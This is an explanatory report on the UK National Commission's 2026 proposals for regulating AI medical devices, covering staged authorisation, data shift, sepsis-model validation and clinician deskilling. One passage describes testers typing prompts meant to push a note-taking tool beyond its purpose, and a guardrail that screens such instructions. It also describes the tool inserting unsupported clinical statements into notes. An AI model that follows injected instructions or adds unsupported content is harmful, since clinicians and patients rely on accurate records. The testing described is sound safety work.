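# Staged authorisation and monitoring in use of AI medical devices: the UK National Commission's proposals

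## How the UK regulates AI medical devices, and what the Commission proposed

An AI medical device is software that uses artificial intelligence and that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as finding signs of a stroke on a brain scan or judging whether a mole might be cancerous. Because of that purpose, it falls under the same body of law as a pacemaker or a thermometer. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates these devices in the UK. On 10 September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body set up by the MHRA, published 44 recommendations for changing the rules. It proposed staged authorisation, in which a new device starts with limited, supervised use and gains wider use as evidence accumulates. It also proposed new ways to manage changes to a device after approval, monitoring throughout a device's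 working life, and better reporting of faults and harm. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. The existing regulatory system will partly determine whether these measures could bring useful devices to patients sooner without causing more harm.

### When software counts as a medical device

The main UK law on medical devices is the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 (UK MDR 2002). Software is a medical device under these regulations if its manufacturer, the company legally responsible for it, intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease in people. The technique the software uses doesn't matter, so a ten-line scoring formula and a large neural network can both qualify.

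Whether software is regulated as a medical device depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the manufacturer states in its labelling, instructions and promotional material. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes recent MHRA guidance on ambient voice technology, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Under this guidance, products intended only to transcribe or summarise a conversation, draft letters, or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review fall outside device regulation. If the manufacturer also claimed that the product could suggest a diagnosis from the same conversation, the purpose would become medical and device law would apply, even if the underlying model were identical.

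The intended purpose also determines what the manufacturer has to prove. In *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, the MHRA explained that manufacturers must hold documented evidence that a product meets the law's "essential requirements" for its intended use. These general requirements cover bias and poor generalisability, which is a model's failure on patients or equipment unlike those it learned from. A chest X-ray reader intended to move suspicious images to the top of a radiologist's queue therefore needs different evidence from one intended to clear normal images without a radiologist looking at them. If a hospital bought the first and used it to clear images, the manufacturer's evidence would not cover that use.

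### Risk classes and who does the checking

General medical devices fall into four classes of rising risk: I, IIa, IIb and III. (Laboratory tests on blood, tissue and other samples have their own categories.) A device's class determines who checks it before it goes on sale.

For most Class I devices, the manufacturer itself assesses the device against the essential requirements, signs a declaration of conformity, registers with the MHRA and applies the UKCA mark, the British conformity mark. NHS guidance limits this self-certification to Class I devices that are not sterile and have no measuring function. Devices in higher classes need an assessment by an Approved Body, a private organisation designated by the MHRA. According to the government guide *Medical devices how to comply with the legal requirements*, an Approved Body reviews the clinical and scientific data, the manufacturing processes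 and the quality management system, the company's procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and its identification number goes below the UKCA mark. The mark shows that a device is fit for its stated purpose and meets safety legislation, as *Medical devices conformity assessment and the CE mark* explains, and the manufacturer may then sell it freely in Great Britain.

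The MHRA does not normally examine devices itself before sale. It oversees the Approved Bodies, keeps the register and acts when problems come to light. A self-certified Class I device may therefore go on sale without any outside party having looked at the evidence. The Commission saw this as a weakness for AI in particular. According to HTN, it found that manufacturers themselves classify many AI-enabled products as Class I, which limits understanding of the risks and benefits to patients, and it suggested that some may warrant more oversight than self-registration.

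### Great Britain, Northern Ireland and the CE mark

These rules apply in England, Scotland and Wales. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulations under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement that keeps it in the EU's market for goods as well as the UK's. A device with a UKCA mark also needs the EU's CE mark to be sold there. The two systems can also place the same software in different classes. The British classification rules are based on a 1993 EU directive, and much software that supports a clinician's decision can qualify as Class I under them. The newer EU rules put software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa at least, so a developer who can self-certify a product in Great Britain may need an outside assessor to sell it in Northern Ireland.

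Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices, which make up around 90% of all devices on the British market, according to the law firm Jones Day in *The UK's MHRA Opens Public Consultation on Indefinite CE Mark Recognition* (2026). This acceptance was due to end, with the last deadline in June 2030. In October 2026 the government said it would make recognition indefinite, which in effect shelves the plan to require a separate British mark, according to Law (2026) in *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition*. The change still needs legislation and parliamentary approval (EconoTimes, *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices*, 2026). If it passes, manufacturers with a current CE mark will be able to sell in Great Britain without further British review before sale. Any new British route to market, including staged authorisation, will have to attract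 manufacturers who already have that alternative.

### What an assessor measures, and when

Three quantities summarise much of the clinical evidence for a diagnostic device. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the device flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the disease, so it depends on the population, not the device.

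Suppose an AI device has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and two clinics each use it on 1,000 patients. The first clinic screens people with no symptoms, 2% of whom have the disease. The second sees patients a doctor is already worried about, 20% of whom have it.

| | Screening clinic (prevalence 2%) | Referral clinic (prevalence 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 20 | 200 |
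| Correctly flagged | 18 | 180 |
| Missed | 2 | 20 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 49 | 40 |
| Share of flagged patients who have the disease | 18 of 67 (27%) | 180 of 220 (82%) |

The software is the same in both columns, but its flags are usually right in the referral clinic and usually false alarms in the screening clinic. The referral clinic also has ten times as many missed cases because it sees ten times as much disease. An assessor who knows only the device's sensitivity and specificity cannot tell how many patients it will help or harm without also knowing where it will be used.

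Pre-market assessment takes such measurements once, before sale. This suited the products legislators designed it for. A manufacturer of hip implants can test samples for wear, gather clinical data and show that its factory keeps making the same implant, so the evidence from the samples applies to every later unit. But some metal-on-metal hip implants passed assessment and then failed early in many patients. This is one reason the law also requires manufacturers to carry out post-market surveillance, which means collecting information about devices in use and acting on it.

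Evidence from a single assessment is a less reliable guide to the later performance of AI devices. The Commission's report, as quoted by HTN, described current approaches as built largely for products that change little, so that one assessment can be reliable. AI products may change rapidly from version to version, and may perform differently between settings depending on the data, the workflow and the staff. The Commission also said that models need regular updates to stay safe and effective, and that the present framework does not make updating easy. A one-off approval can therefore miss a decline in performance or delay the update that would have corrected it.

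### The Commission and its evidence

The MHRA launched the Commission on 26 September 2025. It is a non-statutory body and can only advise. Alastair Denniston, a consultant ophthalmologist and professor of regulatory science at the University of Birmingham, chairs it. His deputy is Henrietta Hughes, a general practitioner and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England.

Four working groups advise a core group of senior figures in the field, according to the MHRA's (2026) summary of the Commission's call for evidence. Hughes chairs the group on health systems, and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, chairs the one on technology. Catherine Sudlow of the University of Edinburgh leads the group for the devolved authorities of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, chairs the group for central government departments, and the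 MHRA provides the secretariat. The press release for the recommendations, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), calls the Commission independent. Such arrangements are common for expert advisory groups, but they are relevant to its independence when it recommends more powers for the MHRA, as it does on enforcement.

The call for evidence ran for about six weeks, closing on 2 February 2026, and drew 761 responses. Individuals sent 511 of these and organisations sent 238, while the other 12 respondents did not say which they were. Patients, members of the public and healthcare professionals made up 59% of the individuals. Among the organisations that described their work, 16% had a healthcare AI product on the market and another 21% were developing one.

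Commentators have most often quoted the finding that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards. This figure should be read with caution because anyone could reply, every question was optional, and people with strong views or a commercial interest are more likely to respond. It also depends on the mix of respondents. Among patients and the public, 81% disagreed (46% of the whole group strongly), whereas only 5% of industry respondents disagreed strongly. Still, at least 58% of every group disagreed. The survey cannot show how often AI devices have harmed anyone, and the MHRA cautioned that the responses are not findings about how well the regulatory system performs.

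Respondents agreed much less about the direction of reform. Asked how the framework affects innovation, 77% of patients and the public called it too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents called it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Healthcare professionals leaned towards the loose answers, by 52% to 37%. Healthcare providers, such as hospitals and practices, leaned towards the restrictive ones, by 48% to 38%. The groups were closer on post-market surveillance. Between 61% and 68% of each group thought the present requirements insufficient, which may explain why the recommendations emphasise monitoring after approval. A regulator can tighten monitoring without first settling whether entry to the market is too easy or too hard.

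*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* reports that the call for evidence was part of a larger exercise involving more than 12,000 people over the year. It included nationally representative polling with the research company Ipsos, discussions with industry and civil society bodies, and workshops in which 78 members of the public weighed the trade-offs at length. The polling is a better guide to general opinion than the 761 responses to the call for evidence, because the people polled did not select themselves in the same way. The Commission says this work found broad support for AI in healthcare, provided there are strong safety standards, meaningful human oversight and openness about when AI is in use.

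### The three areas of the recommendations

The Commission's report, which the MHRA published as *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), groups its proposals into three chapters.

"Proportionate lifecycle regulation" deals with the device and its manufacturer. It means that scrutiny should rise with risk and continue for as long as the device is in use. HTN reports that the Commission wants a clearer definition of when software is a medical device, a classification system that deals with the known limits of Class I self-declaration, and a way to authorise changes to a model in advance. The Commission also proposes staged authorisation, which the press release compares to a learner driver's L-plates, wider use of supervised testing schemes, and stronger enforcement, including fines for manufacturers that break the rules. Other recommendations call for more regular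 reporting on how devices perform and for improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients, clinicians and others tell the MHRA about suspected problems with medicines and devices.

The second chapter, "System-wide responsibility and safe management", covers the organisations that use the devices. The Commission proposes a shared-responsibility model in which manufacturers, providers, professionals and regulators each have their own duties. Contracts between manufacturers and providers would record who controls which risks, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The Department of Health and Social Care and its counterparts in the devolved nations would develop a toolbox for assessing AI readiness, meaning a provider's capacity to deploy, supervise and monitor AI safely. Providers would share their methods and have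 access to a collection of lessons from other providers.

The third area is "trust, transparency and predictability". Patients would learn when AI is used in their care. The public could look up a particular device's safety record, including adverse incidents, much as they can already look up reported side effects of medicines on the MHRA's website. Developers would get more predictable ways to consult regulators early.

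The first area depends heavily on the second. Under the staged route, a new device would go to providers that can demonstrate AI readiness, and they would have to supervise it and gather the evidence needed for fuller authorisation. If few hospitals can do that, either few devices can enter by this route or they will enter with weaker supervision than the Commission intended. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, made a similar point when the report came out. Her charity was the Commission's research partner, and she said the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to implement and monitor AI at the scale now needed.

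### What the government's acceptance changes

The government accepted all 44 recommendations and set out first steps for each in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports the main dates. The MHRA undertook to issue draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices, and to consult at the start of 2027 on which software qualifies as a device and how it should be classified. A full roadmap, with timings and responsibilities for every recommendation, is due by spring 2027. The Commission recommended that the MHRA introduce staged authorisation, but the government has committed only to "exploring" pathways for it.

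Acceptance is a statement of policy. It did not amend UK MDR 2002 or change manufacturers' legal duties. Guidance can explain how existing law applies to AI and can change practice quite quickly, but new legal duties, penalties or kinds of licence require legislation. The relevant legislation is at several stages.

Amendments that the government made in 2025 strengthened the rules on post-market surveillance in Great Britain and are already in force. On 8 May, the MHRA (2026) published new pre-market rules in draft, the Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations, and invited comments. In *UK medical devices reform*, the law firm Hogan Lovells expected the regulations to be adopted in late 2026. Among the main changes, it listed revised classification rules and a route for devices that regulators in Australia, Canada or the United States have already authorised. Work on both sets of rules was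 under way before the Commission reported.

A deeper change depends on the Health Bill, which had reached its committee stage in the House of Lords by late October 2026. According to *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled in Government's Health Bill* (2026), one government amendment would allow for a future system in which the MHRA itself licenses devices, replacing assessment by Approved Bodies. The MHRA would then decide directly on each device before sale, and a licence with conditions attached would be a natural legal basis for staged authorisation. But the amendment would only create the power, and the government would still have to design the system, consult on it and bring detailed regulations to Parliament. The UKCA arrangements stay in place meanwhile. The licence would also cover only devices that enter through the domestic route. About nine in ten medical devices are CE-marked,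 so if AI devices follow the same pattern, most would never need a licence.

The AI Airlock, the MHRA's "regulatory sandbox" for AI medical devices, is the part of the programme that can proceed without new law. In a sandbox, a regulator and companies work through an unsettled regulatory question on real products under supervision, so that the answer can inform later guidance. A place in the Airlock does not authorise a company to sell its device. The MHRA began a pilot phase in 2024 and a second phase in 2025. It opened applications for a third on 6 October 2026, the day of the government's response, and drew the testing themes from the Commission's recommendations. This phase will concentrate on post-market surveillance and the safe management of devices throughout their lifecycle (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026).

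## Why an AI device's performance changes after approval

Pre-market evidence describes how a device performed at particular hospitals during a particular period. The device's later results can differ because the manufacturer has altered the software, because the patients, equipment or materials such as laboratory stains have changed, or because clinicians have started using it in another way. The remedy depends on the cause. Retraining the model, for example, will not help if staff have stopped checking its output.

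### Five things that "adaptive" can mean

Strictly, an adaptive device is one whose model changes after release. But people discussing AI regulation use the word for at least five situations, and in two of them the model does not change.

A locked model's parameters, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output, stay fixed until the manufacturer releases a new version, but the data it receives may soon change. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, lists changes in coding practice, laboratory equipment, patient demographics and clinical practice as reasons models degrade. It also describes the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment in which models built beforehand performed unpredictably.

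A device's performance can also change when the manufacturer releases a new version of its model. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) gives the example of PANProfiler Colorectal, software that analyses slides of bowel cancer tissue. For version 1.1, the company refined the training data and optimised the model, which improved performance without changing the intended purpose. Each version is locked, so performance changes on a known date and the company can test the new version against the old one before releasing it.

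A model that keeps learning in use adjusts its own parameters as new patients' data arrive, so the model a hospital uses in June may differ from the one an assessor examined in January. This is probably the rarest of the five in practice, although it is what the word "adaptive" most naturally suggests. There appears to be no public count of authorised devices that learn in use. The US Food and Drug Administration said in a 2019 discussion paper that the AI devices it had cleared up to then typically had locked algorithms. Most of the updates that companies described in the Airlock were also deliberate, such as retraining a model or rewriting its instructions.

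Products built on a general-purpose language model may also change when the supplier replaces that model, even if the manufacturer's own code stays the same. Airlock participants told the MHRA that such changes are hard to tie to distinct events. TORTUS AI, which makes a note-taking tool for clinicians, found that results varied between models when it used several to identify the medical speciality of each consultation in a test set of almost 500. According to its account in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), GPT-4 left 17 of the notes unclassified, while GPT-5 left none but took about four times as long.

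Finally, an unchanged model can perform differently from one clinic to another, because their scanners, patients or record-keeping may differ. Suppose a device detects 92% of cases at the first five hospitals to adopt it and 80% at the next five, which have older scanners. If both groups see the same number of cases, the pooled figure drops from 92% to 86% as the device spreads, although its performance has not declined at any hospital. A regulator who looked only at the pooled figure might mistake this for a decline over time and look for a fault in the software.

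### Three ways the data can shift

Statisticians use probability distributions to describe changes in the conditions in which a model is used. Let X stand for the inputs a model receives, such as a scan or a set of blood results, and Y for whether the patient has the disease. P(X) is the mix of inputs, P(Y) is the prevalence of the disease, and P(Y | X) is the probability of disease given particular inputs. A diagnostic model is trained to estimate P(Y | X) from its training data.

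In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of an outcome for a given input, P(Y | X), does not. For example, a skin clinic might start to see more patients with darker skin. A given lesion carries the same risk as before, but the model may have learned from few examples like it. DeepX Health, whose software triages skin lesions, brought this problem to the Airlock, where the concern was that good overall performance can hide worse performance in one group. If a model detects 90% of cancers in 95% of patients and 70% in the other 5%, it still detects 89% overall.

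In a prevalence shift, the disease becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes, but people with the disease look as they did before, so P(X | Y) stays the same. In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, so the same findings imply a different risk. For example, a new treatment may lower the risk of death for patients with a given set of blood results. A change in how a hospital codes a diagnosis can have a similar effect, because the recorded outcome changes even though the patients do not.

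Prevalence shift also changes P(Y | X), by Bayes' theorem, but it does so predictably, so a manufacturer can correct for it by rescaling the model's probabilities. Correcting for concept shift usually requires new training data. Several shifts often occur together, which makes the cause hard to identify from performance figures alone.

The difference between the screening and referral clinics compared earlier can also arise within a single clinic as disease prevalence changes over time. At 10% prevalence, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, used on 1,000 patients, flags 90 of the 100 patients with the disease and 90 of the 900 without it, so half of the patients it flags have the disease. If prevalence falls to 1%, the test flags nine of the ten patients with the disease and 99 of the 990 without it, so only about 8% of the patients it flags have the disease.

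The share of alarms that are right is the positive predictive value (PPV), and the general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

This change could happen when an outbreak ends, or when a clinic extends a test from referred patients to routine check-ups. Staff used to half of alarms being right would find that only one in twelve is, and might reasonably start to ignore them. A manufacturer that tracked only sensitivity and specificity would not detect this drop.

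### The Epic sepsis model

One of the most closely studied examples is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It calculated a sepsis risk score for each hospital patient every 15 minutes. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019.

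The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The sepsis model's AUC was 0.63, well below the figure Epic had reported. It raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. By these figures, about one alert in eight was right. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, as only 183 of the sepsis patients it identified had not received antibiotics in good time.

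The study does not show that the model had deteriorated, because it took only one measurement, over one period, and defined sepsis differently from Epic. The difference in definition may explain part of the gap between their results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the study said that Epic was not wrong in its own analysis. He objected that Epic's definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

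Tests of the first version of the sepsis model elsewhere produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Changes in the software cannot explain that spread, because *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) notes that this version had static coefficients. The likely causes are differences in patients, hospital practice and evaluation methods.

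Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems just after each had switched to the new version, and ran the old one silently alongside it for comparison. Although the study used one definition of sepsis throughout, the old version's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems. The new version did better at every site, but its performance also varied. To compare performance at the same sensitivity, the researchers found the score at each site that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

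| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it best at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. But a smaller share of its alarms were correct there than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, roughly half of MetroHealth's alarms would have been correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. The thresholds also differed widely. Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer than 60% with Emory's cut-off of 37.

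The researchers suggest that the model is better at recognising infections that patients arrive with than those that begin in hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth most sepsis cases started in the emergency department, while in Michigan and Oregon fewer than half did. Data quality also mattered. The model does not give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the study had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Its figures therefore cover only patients whose data the model could use.

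The old version stayed in use after Epic released a better one. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still had the first. To find out how the sepsis model was performing, a regulator would have to ask which version each hospital was running and, for the second version, how it had been fine-tuned locally.

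All of this is stronger evidence of variation between places than of decline over time. Wong, Currey and colleagues collected their data straight after each launch, so their data don't show how the second version performed years later. Long-term measurements are scarce because most deployed clinical AI tools "are never systematically re-evaluated", according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*. The Airlock provides a small example of change over time. Octopath, software from University College London that detects dividing cells and other features on digitised tissue slides, had a sensitivity of about 91%, but the MHRA reports notable variation from week to week, which the developers attributed to changes in the patient population. The average would have met a fixed threshold of 90% even though sensitivity fell below it in some weeks.

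### How a successful warning changes the outcome it predicted

Many devices predict events that clinicians then try to prevent. When the clinicians succeed, the patient stays well and the prediction looks like a false alarm in the records. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call these preventive actions "confounding medical interventions" and show that a warning system appears to perform worse as it works better.

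The test from the earlier example can serve as a warning system. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without treatment. The test flags 90 of them and 90 other patients. Clinicians treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents two thirds of the deteriorations in that group.

| | If nobody acted on the alarms | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 40 |
| Of these, flagged by the device | 90 | 30 |
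| Of these, not flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 90% | 75% |
| Apparent specificity | 90% | 84% |
| Apparent PPV | 50% | 17% |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 99% | 99% |

The device makes the same predictions in both columns. With treatment, its alarms prevent 60 deteriorations, but three of its four performance measures fall. If the treatment had worked every time, the device's apparent sensitivity would have been zero. The measure in the last row does not change, because the alarms made no difference to patients who did not get one.

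Ansari and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated extra treatment on top of a published prediction model. In a further simulation, a rise of 16 percentage points in the share of patients treated caused the observed figures to understate sensitivity by about 40% and positive predictive value by about 65%, both in relative terms. A hospital that relied on such figures might switch off a device that was preventing harm.

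They also propose a correction. For PPV it is:

Corrected PPV = observed PPV − (change in the outcome rate caused by the device ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the example, the device cut the rate of deterioration from 10% to 4%, a change of −6 percentage points, and it flagged 18% of patients. Dividing −0.06 by 0.18 gives −0.33, and subtracting that from the observed PPV of 17% restores it to 50%. But nobody can observe how many patients would have deteriorated without the device. A hospital would have to estimate that number from the effect of the treatment, and the estimate will be wrong if treated and untreated patients differ in ways the records do not capture. The method has so far worked in simulations, and only for devices that make a single yes-or-no prediction for each patient. Withholding alarms from a random group of patients would give a less biased estimate, but it may put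 those patients at risk once clinicians rely on the device.

Retraining on such records can harm patients. In the example, 30 of the 180 flagged patients deteriorated after treatment, so a retrained model would put the risk for similar patients at 17%, although it is 50% without treatment. If 17% falls below the alarm threshold, the new version will stop flagging these patients. Clinicians may then no longer treat them early, and more of them will deteriorate. According to *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025), few of the prognostic models under development account for the treatment they prompt. A device that learns continuously could go through this cycle without anyone deciding to release a new version.

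Feedback can also make a device look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order both, making it more likely that the patient is counted as a sepsis case and the alarm as correct. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated their accuracy figures. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which suggests that any such effect was small. But all four health systems had already been using alarms from the old version, so the earlier rate may have had the same bias.

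### A note-taking tool that drifts towards clinical advice

A device can also go beyond its intended purpose without any change to its model. TORTUS transcribes consultations and uses a language model to draft notes and letters for a clinician to review. During the Airlock tests of 2025 and 2026, it was a self-certified Class I device whose stated purpose excluded diagnosis and treatment decisions. TORTUS AI wanted to know how often the notes still contained material that could influence those decisions.

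The company's software split each note into short chunks and checked them against the transcript and anything the clinician had typed in. A language model then assessed whether each unsupported chunk would lead to or change a diagnosis, would start, stop or alter a medication, or could affect clinical decisions in some other way. If any chunk met one of these criteria, the whole note counted as having drifted. "Drift" here means a departure from the intended purpose, not performance drift over time.

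One note from the simulated consultations recorded that the patient had worked at a desk and had no known exposure to chemicals or asbestos, though nothing in the consultation supported this. A doctor who relied on it might dismiss an asbestos-related lung disease. Another note recorded advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had never given. Neither sentence reads like a diagnosis, and a busy clinician could easily miss either error.

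The company tried two safeguards. The Shell checks a draft against its sources and removes or revises unsupported content. The Context Guardrail screens clinicians' typed input to block instructions outside the tool's purpose, such as a request for a treatment plan. In real consultations, 39% of notes showed drift with both safeguards off, 30% with only the guardrail on, 17% with only the Shell on and 20% with both on. In a statistical analysis of 580 consultations, the company found a significant effect for the Shell but no significant effect for the guardrail.

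The guardrail performed better in simulated consultations than in practice. In the simulations, testers added typed prompts designed to change the tool's behaviour. Each safeguard reduced drift, and together they cut it from 56% of notes to 10%. Real clinicians rarely type such instructions, so the guardrail had little to block in ordinary use. It may still be worth having against occasional misuse, but a regulator who had seen only the simulated results would have expected it to reduce drift more than it did.

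The 39% includes every note with at least one doubtful chunk. Across all the text, an average of 2.9% of chunks showed drift, falling to just over 1% with both safeguards on. The company ran the test itself, used a language model to make the judgements, and did not measure whether patients received different care. Even so, one note in five still contained doubtful material with both safeguards on, which leaves clinicians a lot to catch over thousands of consultations.

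The effect on the device's legal status is less clear. According to the MHRA's case study report, a manufacturer should control accidental errors as safety risks, but outputs that it designs or tolerates because they are clinically useful may amount to a new intended purpose. The two are hard to tell apart when a manufacturer knows about the errors and cannot remove them all. New functions can also move a product towards a new intended purpose. TORTUS AI mentioned diagnostic coding, recommendations from clinical guidelines and ordering tests as possible future features of tools like its own, and the MHRA warns that several low-risk additions can together make a product riskier.

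TORTUS now describes its product as the first ambient voice technology with a UKCA certificate in Class IIa, a class that requires an outside assessment. The certified use covers summaries, notes, referral letters and clinical coding, according to *tortus achieves ukca class iia certification*, an announcement from X-on, a commercial partner. It still excludes diagnosis and treatment recommendations and requires a clinician to review every output.

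### When the users change

Clinicians may check an AI system's notes less thoroughly over time. In the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, participants described a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians come to depend on a system because it has proved accurate and then stop checking its notes as intended. This is plausible for TORTUS, because with its safeguards on, the sources supported 98.9% of the text in real notes. The MHRA concluded that regulators and manufacturers should not treat human oversight as a fixed safety control. The workshop participants were giving their informed opinion, and the Airlock did not measure whether clinicians' checking declined.

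Suppose 20 of every 1,000 notes the software drafts contain a serious error. If clinicians catch 90% of these errors, two reach the patient record. If clinicians grow used to the software and catch only 50%, ten do, yet tests of the software would give the same results as before. The comparison with unaided work also matters, because clinicians advising the Airlock pointed out that nobody can guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own notes either.

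Manufacturers sometimes reduce oversight on purpose. DeepX Health used the Airlock to explore whether it could gradually remove the step in which a clinician confirms its software's assessment of a skin lesion. Even if the model stayed the same, an error that a clinician would have caught might then determine whether a patient gets an appointment. The MHRA therefore argues that the technical type of a change is not enough to judge its significance.

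Clinicians who use a device for a long time may also become less skilled at working without it, which matters if a hospital has to switch the device off because of a fault. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this loss of skill in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). The study examined colonoscopy at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps on the screen. It measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

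The study compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. But patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and both periods were short. Patients examined without AI after its introduction may also have differed from the earlier patients, who were all examined without it. The study raises a reasonable concern about lost skill but does not establish that AI caused the fall.

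A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

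| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After it was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. The experienced doctors, who more closely match the Polish group, had 7% lower odds of finding a polyp at the end than at the start, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That range excludes a fall as large as the Polish one, but the two studies counted different things, and six doctors are a small group to generalise from. The Norwegian figures are still compatible with a moderate loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial provides little evidence of how each of them performed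 without AI.

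## Staged authorisation: supervised use before full approval

A manufacturer needs evidence from real use to show how its device performs in ordinary care, but it normally cannot supply the device for that use until it has met the legal requirements. The Commission therefore proposed staged authorisation. A device would enter limited use with less evidence than full approval requires, and close supervision would protect patients while the remaining evidence was collected.

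### What the Commission recommends

The National Commission recommends that the MHRA introduce staged authorisations for new AI models. A model would first go into use "under close supervision and tight guardrails", and would have to demonstrate safety and performance in real use before it received "fuller authorisation". *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* compares this to learner drivers, who in the UK must display L-plates and drive with a qualified person beside them. The stated aim is to give UK patients "world-first access to promising new models".

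According to HTN's account of the full report, the pathway would include "appropriate deployment routes", such as partnerships with providers that can demonstrate sufficient AI readiness. These deployments would have extra risk controls, and the partners would gather evidence to support full regulatory authorisation.

According to Patient Safety Learning, the government has so far committed only to exploring such pathways, so none is in force and manufacturers cannot yet apply.

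Some of the demand for a quicker route came from clinicians. One healthcare professional told the Commission that the UK pathway "feels too restrictive" and obstructs safe, evidence-based innovation, according to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). But the foreword to the Commission's report, published by the MHRA, says that the system must keep out technologies that are unsafe, ineffective or "not yet ready". A device on a staged route is by definition not yet ready for general use, so the two aims are compatible only if devices must meet a minimum standard to enter the route. Supervision can then address the remaining uncertainty about a promising device, but it should not replace evidence that the device works at all.

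### How the idea developed

Early in its work, the Commission reviewed existing checks, including device regulation, clinical safety standards and professional regulation. MHRA's *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes* record that commissioners also agreed unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adopting AI.

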